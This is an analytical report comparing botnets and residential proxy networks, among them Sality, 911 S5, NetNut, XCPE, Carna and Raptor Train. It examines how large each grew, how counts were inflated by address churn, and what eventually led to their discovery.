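A peak of one million reachable machines fits the July 2011 measurement reasonably well, although Europol's date and method are unknown. Four million infections would also fit if most of the infected machines had lost contact.

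The 11 million figure is harder to explain and, if anything, surprisingly low. The February 2011 scan found almost three million addresses in 12 days, and the 2015 sinkholes recorded up to two million in one day. With that many infected machines changing addresses for years, a complete log would very probably contain far more than 11 million. The total must reflect how long somebody kept records and how much of the botnet they could see, as well as how far Sality spread.

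Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Sality "infected more than 11 million devices", but this figure certainly isn't a count of devices. The real number over 23 years could be lower, because of address churn, or higher, because the records are probably incomplete.

The figure of 15,000 may be too low. CrowdStrike published it the day after the disruption. Most of the bots were behind firewalls, so the team had to wait for them to make contact, and a computer that was switched off that day might be missing. All the remaining bots now report to CrowdStrike's sinkholes, so the company should eventually have a better count. But a few missing machines can't explain a fall from hundreds of thousands, which probably happened because people replaced their old computers over the following decade.

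### The date of a takedown decides its size

The operation against Sality depended on a weakness that defenders had known about for years. Every 40 minutes, each bot checked whether the super peers on its list were responding, and it eventually dropped those that weren't. It accepted any machine that replied correctly as a new super peer. CrowdStrike and its partners made the real super peers look invalid and replaced them with their own sinkholes until the bots' lists contained nothing else.

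Falliere concluded in 2011 that one imitation bot couldn't seriously damage Sality's main network, but he suggested that a group of imitation super peers might work against a newer one. According to CrowdStrike, defenders used the same kind of technique against two other peer-to-peer botnets, GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. Europol had been supporting work against Sality since 2017, but for most of that time nobody was willing to do the technical work, and there was no agreement among the authorities of several countries.

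The delay made the final number much smaller. If the peer-to-peer network shrank at a steady rate from about 320,000 in September 2015 to 15,000 in August 2026, it halved roughly every two and a half years and would have stood at about 200,000 in mid-2017. This is only a rough interpolation, and it treats addresses as machines. An equally successful operation in 2017 could therefore have had a takedown figure 13 times as large, although the botnet was no easier or harder to notice then.

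| | Emotet | Qakbot | Sality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report | 2014 | late 2000s | June 2003 |
| Size at first report | no count known | no count known | no count known |
| Earliest size estimate recovered | 120,764 spamming addresses, late 2019 | over 700,000 infections, July 2019 to August 2023 | at least 100,000 computers, 2010 or later |
| Disruption | January 2021 | 29 August 2023 | 31 August 2026 |
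| Figure at disruption | about 1.6 million computers over nine months | the same 700,000 | over 15,000 machines |

The disruption figures range from 15,000 to 1.6 million and reflect police operations, so they don't show a detection threshold.

The closest thing to an early count for any of these botnets is for Sality version 4, a smaller network separate from the main one. Its software seems to have appeared in late 2010, and Falliere was counting its super peers by 1 March 2011. The number rose sharply in May and was well above 300 by July. If version 4 had as many ordinary bots per super peer as the main network, 300 super peers would correspond to 30,000 to 40,000 addresses a day, so it probably had more than that by July. It was smaller in March, but Falliere was already studying its predecessor, which used nearly the same protocol, and this probably made version 4 easy to find that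 early.

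## How did proxy networks such as 911 S5 reach millions of addresses?

Emotet had to email strangers to spread, but a residential proxy network can grow without contacting anyone, because its software comes inside something that people chose to install or buy. After that, the software is mostly idle until a customer uses it. 911 S5, the best documented of these networks, rented out home computers for about eight years before anyone seems to have published where the computers came from.

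### How a home connection ends up for sale

911 S5 got many of its computers through free VPN (virtual private network) programs, which send a user's traffic through another computer, often to hide the user's location. *Illegitimate residential proxy services* describes how Frappier, Plante and Joly analyzed two of these programs at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada.

Mask VPN and Dew VPN worked as VPNs, but in the background they also connected the user's computer to one of 911's command servers. They kept that connection open and sent a regular signal to show that the computer was online. 911 then offered the computer's internet address for rent. When a customer chose that address, the customer's traffic went to the command server, through the open connection to the user's computer, and then to the website, so to the website's owner it appeared to come from an ordinary household.

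About 15 minutes after the researchers installed the VPN, their test machines were for sale. Because the home computer made the connection itself, 911 didn't have to get past the router's firewall or search the internet for vulnerable machines.

911 also paid other people to install its software. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) found an archived page for "ExE Bucks", a programme aimed at people who already controlled hacked computers or websites. It paid a set amount per installation, with higher rates for Europe, Canada and the United States. How fast such a network grows depends on how much its operator is willing to pay. The growth alarm that Zou and colleagues designed would not detect this growth, because buying installations produces no scanning.

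Smart TVs are a newer source of addresses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Spur, a company that tracks proxy services, found proxy components in 42% of the apps available for LG's TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Some proxy apps are open about using their users' connections. *CloudRouter* (Sean S., 2024), an article for Spur, lists EarnApp and Honeygain among those that pay users a little for each gigabyte. These users' connections carry the same kind of traffic as a victim's, so an outsider can't tell from the traffic whether the owner agreed.

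### Why the traffic doesn't stand out

A proxy customer usually wants to reach a real website, such as a bank or a shop, so a network telescope records nothing.

The seller has a commercial reason to stop customers from using rented connections for scanning or spam, because websites and email providers block addresses used this way, and a blocked address is worth less. 911 told KrebsOnSecurity that it prevented scanning, spam and torrent file sharing. It also claimed to block access to the home networks behind its proxies, but Frappier and colleagues reported that customers could reach shared resources there, so its account isn't reliable. But Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, did describe some of 911's addresses as "very clean" in a later KrebsOnSecurity article (2022).

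American authorities traced 560,529 fraudulent claims on pandemic relief programmes to 911 S5's addresses, with losses of about $5.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Wang* (2023), the indictment of the alleged operator. The indictment also lists 613,841 American addresses in the network. If all the claims came from American addresses, that is an average of less than one claim per address. Some addresses must have sent many more, but an official who looked up a typical claim would have found a single application from a home connection.

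Antivirus products didn't help much either. Frappier and colleagues checked six of the VPN programs' files on VirusTotal, and at most two of nearly 70 products flagged each one. Prosecutors allege that the operator, YunHe Wang, hired a specialist around 2019 to encrypt the software so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it, and put pressure on companies to approve it. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, told a reader that antivirus companies had treated 911's software as "potentially unwanted", a milder label than malware, partly because makers of such programs often sue.

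### 911 S5 from launch to closure

According to the indictment, Wang and others began developing the software as early as 2011. He registered the domain 911.re in May 2014 and ran the service until July 2022, using about 150 servers, roughly half of them leased from American companies. These are allegations, but other evidence supports much of this account. In 2022, KrebsOnSecurity had already connected Wang's name to 911's early domain names and found copies of the service's website from 2016.

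Anyone could buy access, and customers paid mainly in cryptocurrency. They could choose an address by country, city, postcode or internet provider, which helped people using stolen credit cards appear to live near the cards' owners. A forum user was advertising 911 to other criminals by 2016. The service gained many customers when two competitors, VIP72 and LuxSocks, closed in August 2021 and January 2022. Prosecutors said Wang made more than $99 million from the service between 2018 and July 2022.

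Investigators came to 911 S5 through a fraud case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, criminals in Ghana and the United States had used its addresses to place about 2,525 orders with stolen cards at an online shop for the American military. The orders were worth $5.5 million, but fraud checks and investigators kept the loss to about $254,000. The announcement doesn't date the fraud case, so it is unclear how long the authorities knew about the network before the public did.

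Frappier and colleagues began their project in January 2021 and presented the results in June 2022. They rented addresses from 911 and, with help from research partners, recorded the traffic of several computers behind those addresses. The traffic led them to Mask VPN, and analysing Mask VPN led them to Dew VPN. They still thought the service had started in early 2018, almost four years after Wang registered its domain.

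KrebsOnSecurity published an investigation of 911 on 18 July 2022, and the company closed ten days later. It said it closed because hackers had manipulated customers' balances and then destroyed its data and backups. This explanation comes only from 911, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it.

### The return and the arrest

The closure left the software on people's computers, and according to the indictment, someone could rebuild the network at any time. In February 2024, Sean S. reported that this had happened. A new service called CloudRouter had almost the same customer program as 911 and sent requests to the same paths on its servers. He searched the web for phrases from Mask VPN's licence agreement and found PaladinVPN, another free VPN. When he ran it, his address appeared for sale on CloudRouter almost immediately.

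Prosecutors already knew about CloudRouter and PaladinVPN. The indictment, which a court kept sealed from May 2023 until May 2024, lists both services' domains among the property to be forfeited. So the authorities knew of a proxy network for about nine months before Spur, a company whose business is finding such networks, reported it. The date of a first report therefore can't show when investigators first recognised a network.

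Police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024. In the same operation, authorities in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers belonging to the old service and its successor. On 28 May, the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, two associates and three companies.

### What the 19 million addresses were

The Justice Department put the network's size at more than 19 million internet addresses, and the FBI's director called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever". KrebsOnSecurity (2024) wrongly reported the government's figure as 19 million "individual computers". The indictment describes "millions of computers" that together made about 19 million addresses available by July 2022.

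The 19 million is a running total over the service's roughly eight years. According to the indictment, 911 S5 offered at least 200,000 of these addresses at any given time. That figure seems unlikely for its first months, but it fits Kilmer's count of nearly 200,000 for sale in mid-2022.

Nineteen million is 95 times 200,000, and the service ran for about 98 months. If the list always held 200,000 addresses, each would have had to be replaced about once a month to reach that total. Much of this turnover could have come from infected computers changing addresses, and the rest from new victims replacing old ones.

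The American figures suggest that churn mattered a lot. In 2022 more than 42,000 of the nearly 200,000 proxies on offer, or about 21%, were in the United States, but American addresses made up only 3% of the 19 million. If the 2022 numbers had held throughout the life of the service, each American proxy would have used about 15 addresses and each proxy elsewhere about 116. The most likely reason is that internet providers elsewhere changed their customers' addresses more often, although the mix of countries may also have shifted over the years.

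Frappier and colleagues found 118,804 addresses between November 2021 and April 2022. This must have been a partial sample. Because the addresses on offer kept changing, a complete log over five and a half months should have contained far more than were available at any one moment. A full round of collection took about a week, and the researchers described the network's true extent as unknown.

None of these figures describes the network that police shut down in May 2024. Three months earlier, Spur was tracking about 140,000 CloudRouter addresses, less than 1% of the headline number.

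### Television boxes

The larger networks of 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on cheap Android television boxes, and several of these networks shared devices. In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people or organisations in China, accusing them of running one such botnet, BADBOX 2.0 (The Hacker News, 2026). Google later found that software from IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company, had played a key role in adding devices to BADBOX 2.0, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026).

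Google took action against IPIDEA itself in January 2026. In one week that month, it had observed more than 550 groups of hackers and spies using IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The news site CyberScoop reports that the action removed millions of devices but disabled only part of the infrastructure. The summary site uinat.pages.dev (2026) gives a more exact figure, reporting that the network company Lumen observed a daily average of about 8.5 million proxies. The site has no evident editorial checks, so this figure needs confirmation from Lumen's own data.

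The next large case was NetNut, a proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on NASDAQ. NetNut registered its main domain in January 2017. On 19 June 2026, three security firms published evidence that its addresses came from a botnet called Popa, and on 2 July the FBI announced it had seized hundreds of domains. Alarum had marketed its software as a way for people to share bandwidth by consent, but Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports that technical reviews found no clear notice or request for consent in the apps that carried it.

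Google estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, but said the size of such networks is extremely hard to estimate. One difficulty is that companies sell each other's addresses. Many brands were reselling NetNut's network under their own names, so adding up the brands would count the same devices several times. After IPIDEA lost devices in January, it bought capacity from competitors. A proxy service can therefore regain its advertised size without infecting more devices.

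The XCPE botnet's malicious software was already in the Android TV boxes when people bought them. Google and its partners announced on 2 November 2026 that they had disrupted the botnet, and Google accused Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, of deliberately building the backdoor. Videostrong's boxes had official Google certification, which requires security tests. According to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*, the company passed those tests by disguising its code and loading the malware only after the device first started. The software had been in active development since at least 2024.

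Owners had little chance of noticing or removing the malware. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) describes how the main component switched off Android's built-in malware protection and reinstalled itself from a protected part of the device's storage after each restart. Videostrong sold access to other criminals, who added their own programs for proxies, advertising fraud or further infections, so one box could run programs for several of them while its owner was using it.

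The announcement contained two figures, and adding them together would overstate the size of XCPE. The first is more than 1.3 million devices with the XCPE backdoor, nearly all of them television boxes. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks and took part in the operation, thinks this is much too low and has identified about 180 further models. The second is Google's estimate that Videostrong's criminal customers had infected at least 10 million additional devices in other ways. Google expected those customers to lose access to these devices because it had also taken down their command domains.

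These totals also overlap with the earlier ones, so one television box could appear in three of the published counts. Google found NetNut components made for BADBOX 2.0, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* lists NetNut among the proxy services whose software ran on Videostrong's boxes.

The largest figure of 2026 comes from the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2026), which announced on 2 June that it and the Dutch police had acted against 200 servers controlling at least 17 million infected computers, tablets and phones. A security researcher had reported the network to the centre. In the announcement, the NCSC didn't explain how the devices were counted or over what period, and it didn't call the network a proxy service. A Dutch press report, summarised in Slashdot's *Botnet of More Than 17 Million Devices Dismantled* (2026),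 linked the network to ASOCKS, a Russian proxy seller. Until someone publishes the counting method, the 17 million could be anything from the number of devices infected at one time to a running total of addresses.

### Kimwolf and Aisuru: similar devices used for attacks

Kimwolf also infected Android television boxes, but its operators used it to flood websites and networks with traffic. It began to form around September 2025 and had spread to more than 2 million devices by January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

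Kimwolf grew this quickly by exploiting the proxy networks. Its operators rented connections from IPIDEA and used them to reach into the home networks those connections ran through, where they infected other Android devices that the router's firewall would normally have protected. They didn't need to scan the open internet, so telescopes would have recorded little of the botnet's growth, and it became conspicuous through its attacks.

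Kimwolf was an Android version of Aisuru, a botnet that set a record in September 2025 with an attack of 29.7 terabits per second. The attack lasted only 69 seconds but was nearly 48 times the size of Mirai's attack on KrebsOnSecurity in 2016. In March 2026 the authorities seized the servers and domains of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected three million devices in total. Officials attributed about 200,000 attacks to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 attack commands to Mossad.

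Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, told CyberScoop that an attack is often "just advertising for the size of an operator's botnet". People who rent out attacks need to show potential customers what they can do, and the attacks they use as proof are public. A proxy seller can instead show customers a list of addresses without disturbing anyone.

The attacks also drew attention to the quieter networks on the same devices. Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January 2026, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that this led dozens of proxy companies to close the security hole Kimwolf had used, which broke the botnet into smaller pieces. The research also interested the Motion Picture Association, which objects to the boxes because people use them to watch pirated films. It helped Synthient buy several popular models and take them apart, and in November Synthient published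 an analysis of one brand that contained Videostrong's malware. Kimwolf seems to have sped up the examination of boxes that had been on sale for years, although Google had several partners besides Synthient in the XCPE operation, so that botnet might well have come to light anyway.

### How long each network took to come to light

For a proxy network, the closest equivalent of a first report is the first public account of the hijacked devices behind it.

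| Network | Main use | Start | First report | Delay | Size around that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 911 S5 | proxies | May 2014 (domain registered) | June 2022 | 8 years | nearly 200,000 addresses on offer |
| NetNut and Popa | proxies | January 2017 (domain registered) | June 2026 (link between them) | up to 9 years | at least 2 million devices |
| XCPE | proxies, advertising fraud | 2024 or earlier | November 2026 | about 2 years or more | over 1.3 million devices |
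| Kimwolf | attacks | about September 2025 | January 2026 at the latest | about 4 months or less | over 2 million devices |
| Mirai | attacks | 1 August 2016 | 31 August 2016 | 30 days | probably 65,000 to 200,000 devices |

Microleaves, another proxy service, would fit with the first three. It was ten years old when a breach in July 2022 revealed the locations of tens of millions of computers running its software, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Like 911, it had a history of paying people to install its software on computers without making this clear to the owners.

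The delays for the proxy networks are rough. A domain registration shows only when a company started, which may be well before it first used a hijacked device. Researchers may have known Popa as a botnet before they connected it to NetNut, and someone may have described an XCPE box before November 2026. Even if NetNut had used only willing participants until 2022, its delay would still be four years, about twelve times Kimwolf's.

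NetNut and Kimwolf make the most useful comparison, because both had around 2 million devices and both used television boxes, yet Kimwolf came to light within months and NetNut took years. That difference is easier to explain by Kimwolf's attacks than by a size threshold, although Kimwolf was also easier to find because it was related to Aisuru, which security companies were already watching.

### Were these networks ever hidden?

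911 S5 had a public website with a price list, and NetNut's owner was listed on a stock exchange. Security companies tracked both services. If an advertisement counts as a first report, the delay before 911 S5 was first reported falls from eight years to almost nothing.

This objection is correct about the services, but buyers and researchers usually couldn't tell which devices the addresses came from or whether the owners had agreed. In 2024 Spur was tracking about 22 million residential proxy addresses, and Sean S. estimated that it couldn't name a definite source for 80% of them. The 22 million includes addresses from people who had knowingly joined a paid scheme, and churn inflates the count. Still, Spur probably knew as much about this market as anyone outside it.

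Even the companies that sell proxy access may not know that a device's owner never consented. One of the proxy programs on Videostrong's boxes came from Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company. Oxylabs told KrebsOnSecurity that its software works only after receiving a signal that the owner has consented, and that a supplier had faked these signals. The supplier had signed a contract, and Oxylabs had seen its consent screen. Oxylabs has an obvious interest in saying this, but its account is plausible because the supplier controls the device that sends the signal.

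Where the addresses came from also seems to have mattered more than how openly they were sold. 911 and NetNut advertised for years without visible harm. 911 closed ten days after KrebsOnSecurity described how it got its computers, and the FBI seized NetNut's domains 13 days after the link to Popa became public. Publication may not have caused either event, because 911 blamed hackers for its closure and the FBI must have started preparing before the link was public.

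The sources of the addresses weren't always well hidden. ProxyGate, an earlier 911 program, told users that they were joining a proxy network, and by 2020 antivirus products were detecting it so often that Wang moved on to other programs. On a strict reading, those detections count as the first report, which would shorten the delay before 911 was first reported to about six years or less. Sean S. found PaladinVPN with just a web search, though it helped that he already knew Mask VPN's licence text. Somebody could probably have exposed 911 much earlier, and it may have lasted so long partly because few people were trying to expose it.

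The size of 911 S5 was never secret. Customers could browse the addresses on offer, and Kilmer's estimate of nearly 200,000 was a count of proxies for sale. A network of 200,000 paid volunteers would have produced much the same listing and traffic, so counting the addresses couldn't have shown that 911 S5 was a botnet.

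## Which large networks went unnoticed, and which small ones did not?

In 2012 one person ran a botnet of about 420,000 devices, more than twice the number of proxies 911 S5 usually offered. Nobody seems to have reported it publicly until the operator did. A decade later, researchers found an espionage network whose main part usually had fewer than a hundred devices. This suggests that size doesn't determine when people notice a botnet.

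### Carna, the botnet that announced itself

The operator of the large botnet, Carna, described it in an anonymous paper, *Internet Census 2012*. The project began with a joke about trying to log in to random addresses with "root" as both user name and password. After trying about 100,000 addresses, the operator estimated that at least 100,000 devices on the internet would let in anyone who guessed an obvious password. A device trying ten addresses a second should find another such device within an hour. If every new device joined the search, the number of devices would double each hour and reach 100,000 in about 16.5 hours.

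Carna reached about 100,000 devices within a day and grew to about 420,000 as the operator adapted the software to more kinds of hardware. About 85% of them, or roughly 357,000, were reachable at any time. The operator used them to map the internet from March to December 2012.

Over three months in mid-2012, Carna sent about 4 trillion probes to 3.6 billion addresses to find out which services each one offered. That is an average of about 1,100 probes per address, or some 3,000 a day for a company with a block of 256 addresses. Sality's 2011 scan, which also drew no public report, sent a block of that size only about 26 probes a day. Carna also tried to log in to every address over Telnet once a day. Any large network telescope running at the time must have recorded this traffic.

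The operator even left a file on the devices describing the project and giving an email address, for security researchers, internet providers or police who might notice. The paper doesn't mention anyone writing to that address, though an anonymous author had good reasons to leave out any correspondence. Some people may well have seen the file, but if so, they didn't make their discovery public.

Carna's operator announced the botnet on the mailing list Full Disclosure (2013) on 17 March 2013. By then most copies of the software had shut themselves down, so the live network had probably shrunk to a small fraction of its earlier size when it was first reported. All these figures come from the operator.

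The paper also reports that, while testing the software on a few thousand devices, Carna's operator found an unfamiliar file on one of them that contained the names of several flooding attacks. The file belonged to Aidra, a bot that had become public only days earlier. The operator believed Aidra had infected a little more than half as many devices as Carna did on its first day. The smaller, more aggressive botnet therefore became public first, but the paper doesn't say who published it, and it may have been Aidra's author.

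### Windigo: noticed early, measured late

Windigo ran on web and mail servers. Its operators stole login details, sent spam and redirected visitors to malicious pages. According to ESET's *Operation Windigo* press release, the operators installed their back door by hand, without exploiting a software flaw, so network telescopes had little to record.

ESET's *Hunting the beast* (2017) credits the Linux Foundation with first detecting part of Windigo, in 2011. LWN's *10,000 Linux servers hit by malware* (2014) lists the foundation's own kernel.org site, which distributes the core of the Linux operating system, among the compromised systems. LWN also dates the start of Windigo to 2011, so a victim noticed part of it in its first year.

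Identifying the network that part belonged to took much longer. The security company ESET began investigating in March 2013, after another company, Sucuri, sent it a sample of one of the malicious programs. A year later, ESET's *Operation Windigo* (2014) reported that the attackers had compromised over 25,000 servers in two years and that more than 10,000 were still infected.

Windigo therefore went unnoticed for either less than a year or about three years, depending on whether finding one infected organisation counts as noticing it. Nobody seems to have published a figure for its size in 2011. It must have been fairly noticeable by 2014, when it was sending over 35 million spam messages a day. But if 10,000 servers sent equal shares, each sent about 3,500 a day, which might not stand out on a machine that also sends a lot of legitimate email.

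### VPNFilter: half a million devices and a deadline

Talos, the research group of network equipment maker Cisco, publicly reported the VPNFilter malware in May 2018. It estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 home and office routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries, and had been growing quietly since at least 2016. The operators could steal website passwords passing through a device or make the device permanently unusable.

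Talos had been studying VPNFilter for several months with other companies and law enforcement, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention. It published its research unfinished because it feared that another attack on Ukraine was close. On 8 May new infections had risen sharply, nearly all of them in Ukraine, and most of the Ukrainian devices used a separate command server. VPNFilter also shared code with BlackEnergy, malware that attackers had used against Ukraine before.

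So the date of the first report depended on where new infections were appearing, and the figure of 500,000 is VPNFilter's size after months of private study. QNAP, which made some of the storage devices, knew about certain aspects of VPNFilter before Talos did and had worked to counter them. It is unknown how large VPNFilter was when either company first noticed it.

### Raptor Train: fourteen months between discovery and publication

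Raptor Train consisted of routers, cameras and storage devices, and its operators appear to have used it for Chinese state espionage. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, found it in mid-2023 while investigating compromised routers and traced it back to May 2020.

Raptor Train is the best evidence here that a botnet's size affects whether it is noticed. In the months around its discovery, it grew from about 10,000 active devices to a peak of over 60,000, and from at most three active command servers to more than ten. This sudden growth may have drawn Black Lotus Labs' attention. But the team was already looking at hijacked routers and doesn't say whether the growth mattered, so a similar investigation in 2022 might have found a much smaller Raptor Train.

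The public didn't hear about the botnet until September 2024, when the FBI disrupted it. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* says that Black Lotus Labs had identified it in July 2023. The botnet averaged about 30,000 active devices in August 2024, half its peak. Anyone who dated its discovery from the first public report would be 14 months late and would miss the peak.

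The published sizes also look incompatible:

| Date | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | over 60,000 active devices | Black Lotus Labs |
| January–March 2024 | under 10,000 active devices | Black Lotus Labs |
| June 2024 | over 260,000 devices | New Zealand's NCSC |
| June 2024 | over 1.2 million records in the operators' database | IC3 |
| August 2024 | about 30,000 active devices on average | Black Lotus Labs |
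| September 2024 | more than 200,000 devices | Justice Department |

Turnover explains most of the differences. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gives a figure of 260,000 devices, without a time window, in *Cyber security agencies call out PRC-linked 'botnet' and provide mitigation advice*, its summary of a joint advisory by several governments. Black Lotus Labs' *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024) found that devices in a sample of about 30,000 bots stayed active for 17.44 days on average, because restarting a device usually removed the malware. If 30,000 devices are active at a time and each lasts that long, 260,000 will have passed through in about five months, so the 260,000 could be a count over a few months.

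The advisory from IC3 (2024), the FBI's internet crime centre, says the database covered devices exploited at the time as well as earlier. If each of the 1.2 million records represents one infection of average length, about 14,000 devices were infected at any one time, on average, since May 2020. If Raptor Train began only in mid-2021, as the governments say, the average was about 19,000. Both averages are much closer to Black Lotus Labs' counts than to 260,000.

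### Two small worms that did damage

The Morris Worm of 1988 was small only by later standards, and people noticed it within hours. It kept reinfecting the same machines until so many copies were running that the machines slowed down or stopped, so administrators could notice it without knowing how many machines were infected.

The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked computers running firewall products from one security company and infected about 12,000 of them in under an hour. It wrote random data over parts of their disks until the computers crashed, which gave their owners a reason to investigate. Witty would have attracted attention even without the damage, because it scanned random addresses very fast and CAIDA's network telescope recorded the outbreak.

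### The KV botnet: about a hundred devices, found by accident

The KV botnet was smaller than either worm and did no obvious damage to the devices it used. It had two main parts. The KV cluster relayed data for Chinese state hackers and usually had fewer than 100 infected devices in a given month, mostly old small-office routers and firewalls. The JDY cluster searched the internet for targets and averaged about 800 devices a month.

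*Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall* describes how Black Lotus Labs found the KV-botnet while tracking other malware on similar routers. The team noticed a server that didn't fit that malware and sorted the devices that contacted the server by make and model. One NETGEAR firewall had kept a connection open for several days and transferred a large amount of data to or from an address at an internet provider in Guam. At first, the team could find only two chains of hijacked devices on the island. Searching for the same pattern led them to more victims, including a telecommunications company and part of the territorial government.

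The targets and equipment matched those in Microsoft's May 2023 account of a group it called Volt Typhoon. Activity on the botnet also fell in the weeks after Microsoft and several governments published their findings. So the Guam intrusions showed the team that the server and its few dozen routers were worth pursuing, although they hadn't led the team to the server. The FBI may have found the botnet another way. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* says that agents removed the malware from hundreds of American routers in December 2023, but not how they had learned of it.

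Black Lotus Labs believed the operators worked hard to avoid detection and kept the KV cluster as small as its work allowed. These precautions may have delayed its discovery, since the earliest traces of the botnet date from February 2022, 22 months before the first report.

The JDY cluster was easier to see because it is used for scanning. Monitoring systems had already flagged many of its routers as internet scanners. But those flags didn't show that the same operator controlled the routers, and Black Lotus Labs appears to have been the first to make that connection.

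Like the KV botnet, a network of hundreds of routers controlled by Russian military intelligence was small but still came to light. The Justice Department disrupted it in January 2024.

### What gave each network away

The table gives the live population as close as possible to the moment when someone recognised each network.

| Network | Time running | Who noticed | What gave it away | Live population |
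| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carna | about a year | its operator | the operator's announcement | about 357,000 while running, few at the announcement |
| Windigo | under a year (one victim), about 3 years (full extent) | Linux Foundation, then Sucuri and ESET | a break-in, then a malicious file | unknown in 2011, over 10,000 in 2014 |
| VPNFilter | about 2 years | Cisco Talos and partners | not stated | at least 500,000 at publication |
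| Raptor Train | 2 to 3 years | Black Lotus Labs | an investigation of compromised routers | 10,000 to 60,000 |
| KV botnet | up to 22 months | Black Lotus Labs | a server found while tracking other malware | about 100, plus about 800 in JDY |
| Morris Worm | hours | administrators | machines slowing down | up to 6,000 |
| Witty | hours at most | victims and telescope operators | ruined disks and heavy scanning | up to 12,000 |

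Damage to a single victim can expose a botnet of any size. So can an intrusion, if the victim investigates it, as the Linux Foundation did and as did the online shop for the American military whose fraud case involved 911 S5. A larger botnet is more likely to hit a victim that investigates, but the choice of victims matters at least as much as size. A hundred routers relaying data out of telecommunications companies put their operator at greater risk of discovery than a hundred thousand that only fetch web pages.

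Researchers also find networks while looking for something else. They are more likely to find a network with many bots and command servers, but their chances also depend on how much traffic they can see and what they are already studying. Black Lotus Labs, which can search records from Lumen's international network, found both the KV botnet and Raptor Train, although Raptor Train had at least a hundred times as many devices as the KV cluster. More recently it discovered KadNap, a network of hijacked routers that it has watched grow past 14,000 devices since August 2025. One team with an unusually good view of traffic found all three, so a network's chances of discovery depend partly on whether such a team exists.

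Traffic volume is the trigger for discovery most closely tied to a botnet's size. It exposed Conficker and could have exposed Mirai on its first day. But volume depends on how much each bot sends as well as on the number of bots, and someone has to find the traffic worth explaining. Carna sent enormous volumes for months, apparently without anyone publicly tracing them to a botnet.

Raptor Train did produce one signal that only a large or very active network could. Its bots looked up one of their command domains so often that in June 2024 the domain entered Cisco's ranking of the most popular domains. By August it was also in Cloudflare's top million. Black Lotus Labs had by then known about the network for about a year. The ranking may have helped the operators, because some security tools automatically trust domains on such lists.

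Operators can also reveal their own networks. Carna's operator chose to announce the network, while the proxy company Microleaves exposed its own through a data breach. Neither disclosure had much to do with size, although Carna's operator might have been less likely to announce a census that used only a thousand devices.

### Were the quiet networks only late?

All these networks were eventually discovered, so a defender of the size explanation could argue that the large ones show that discovery can take years, not that a large network can stay hidden forever. This is right for Windigo, VPNFilter and Raptor Train. Somebody had noticed each one well before the public announcement, and nothing suggests that their operators could have stayed hidden indefinitely.

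Carna is different because its operator finished the work and let the botnet shut down before telling anyone. Without the announcement, the only evidence would have been old traffic records and perhaps a few people's memories of a strange file on a router. Researchers might still have reconstructed the botnet from telescope data, as they did with Sality's scan, but only after it was gone. Nobody knows how many other botnets shut down without an announcement.

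The KV botnet went undiscovered for up to 22 months with about a hundred devices in its main cluster, while VPNFilter went undiscovered for about two years and reached half a million. Staying small therefore did not give the KV operators far more time than VPNFilter's operators had. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that size does not speed up discovery, because VPNFilter may have been small for most of those two years, and Talos gives no monthly counts before 2018.

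A botnet can go undetected long enough for its operator to do everything it was built for. Carna completed its internet census, and VPNFilter's operators could have disabled hundreds of thousands of devices before most owners had heard of the malware.

Discovery doesn't always stop a network from growing. ESET's *Ebury botnet alive & growing* reports that attackers had installed Ebury, the Windigo network's back door, on almost 400,000 servers over the years, and that more than 100,000 were still compromised in late 2023. The latter figure is about ten times the number ESET gave when it exposed Windigo in 2014.

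The JDY cluster recovered too. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reported that it fell from around 1,500 devices to about 650 in the weeks after the FBI's operation, which seems to have been aimed at the KV cluster. In June 2026, two and a half years after the lab's first report, Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reported that it had over 1,500 devices again.

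## Do the cases point to a size at which detection becomes likely?

The KV botnet had about 900 devices across its two clusters when Black Lotus Labs reported it. NetNut and Kimwolf each had around two million when they came to light. The table orders the main networks by live population at first report, with unknown sizes last. Conficker had no single disruption date, so its entry is a Conficker Working Group count from Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. That count included 1.2 million addresses with variant C, so the group must have made the count after it began blocking domain names.

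| Network | Time to first report | Live size then | Size at disruption | What the disruption figure counts | What led to the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KV botnet | up to 22 months | about 900 | hundreds | American routers cleaned | a server found while tracking other malware |
| Windigo | under 1 year (one victim), about 3 years (whole network) | unknown in 2011, over 10,000 in 2014 | no figure | | a break-in, then a malicious file |
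| Raptor Train | over 4 years (private discovery after about 3) | about 30,000 | about 30,000 | average active devices in a month | an investigation of compromised routers |
| Conficker | about 1 day | over 100,000 | just under 4.6 million | addresses, period not stated | scanning that specialists were watching for |
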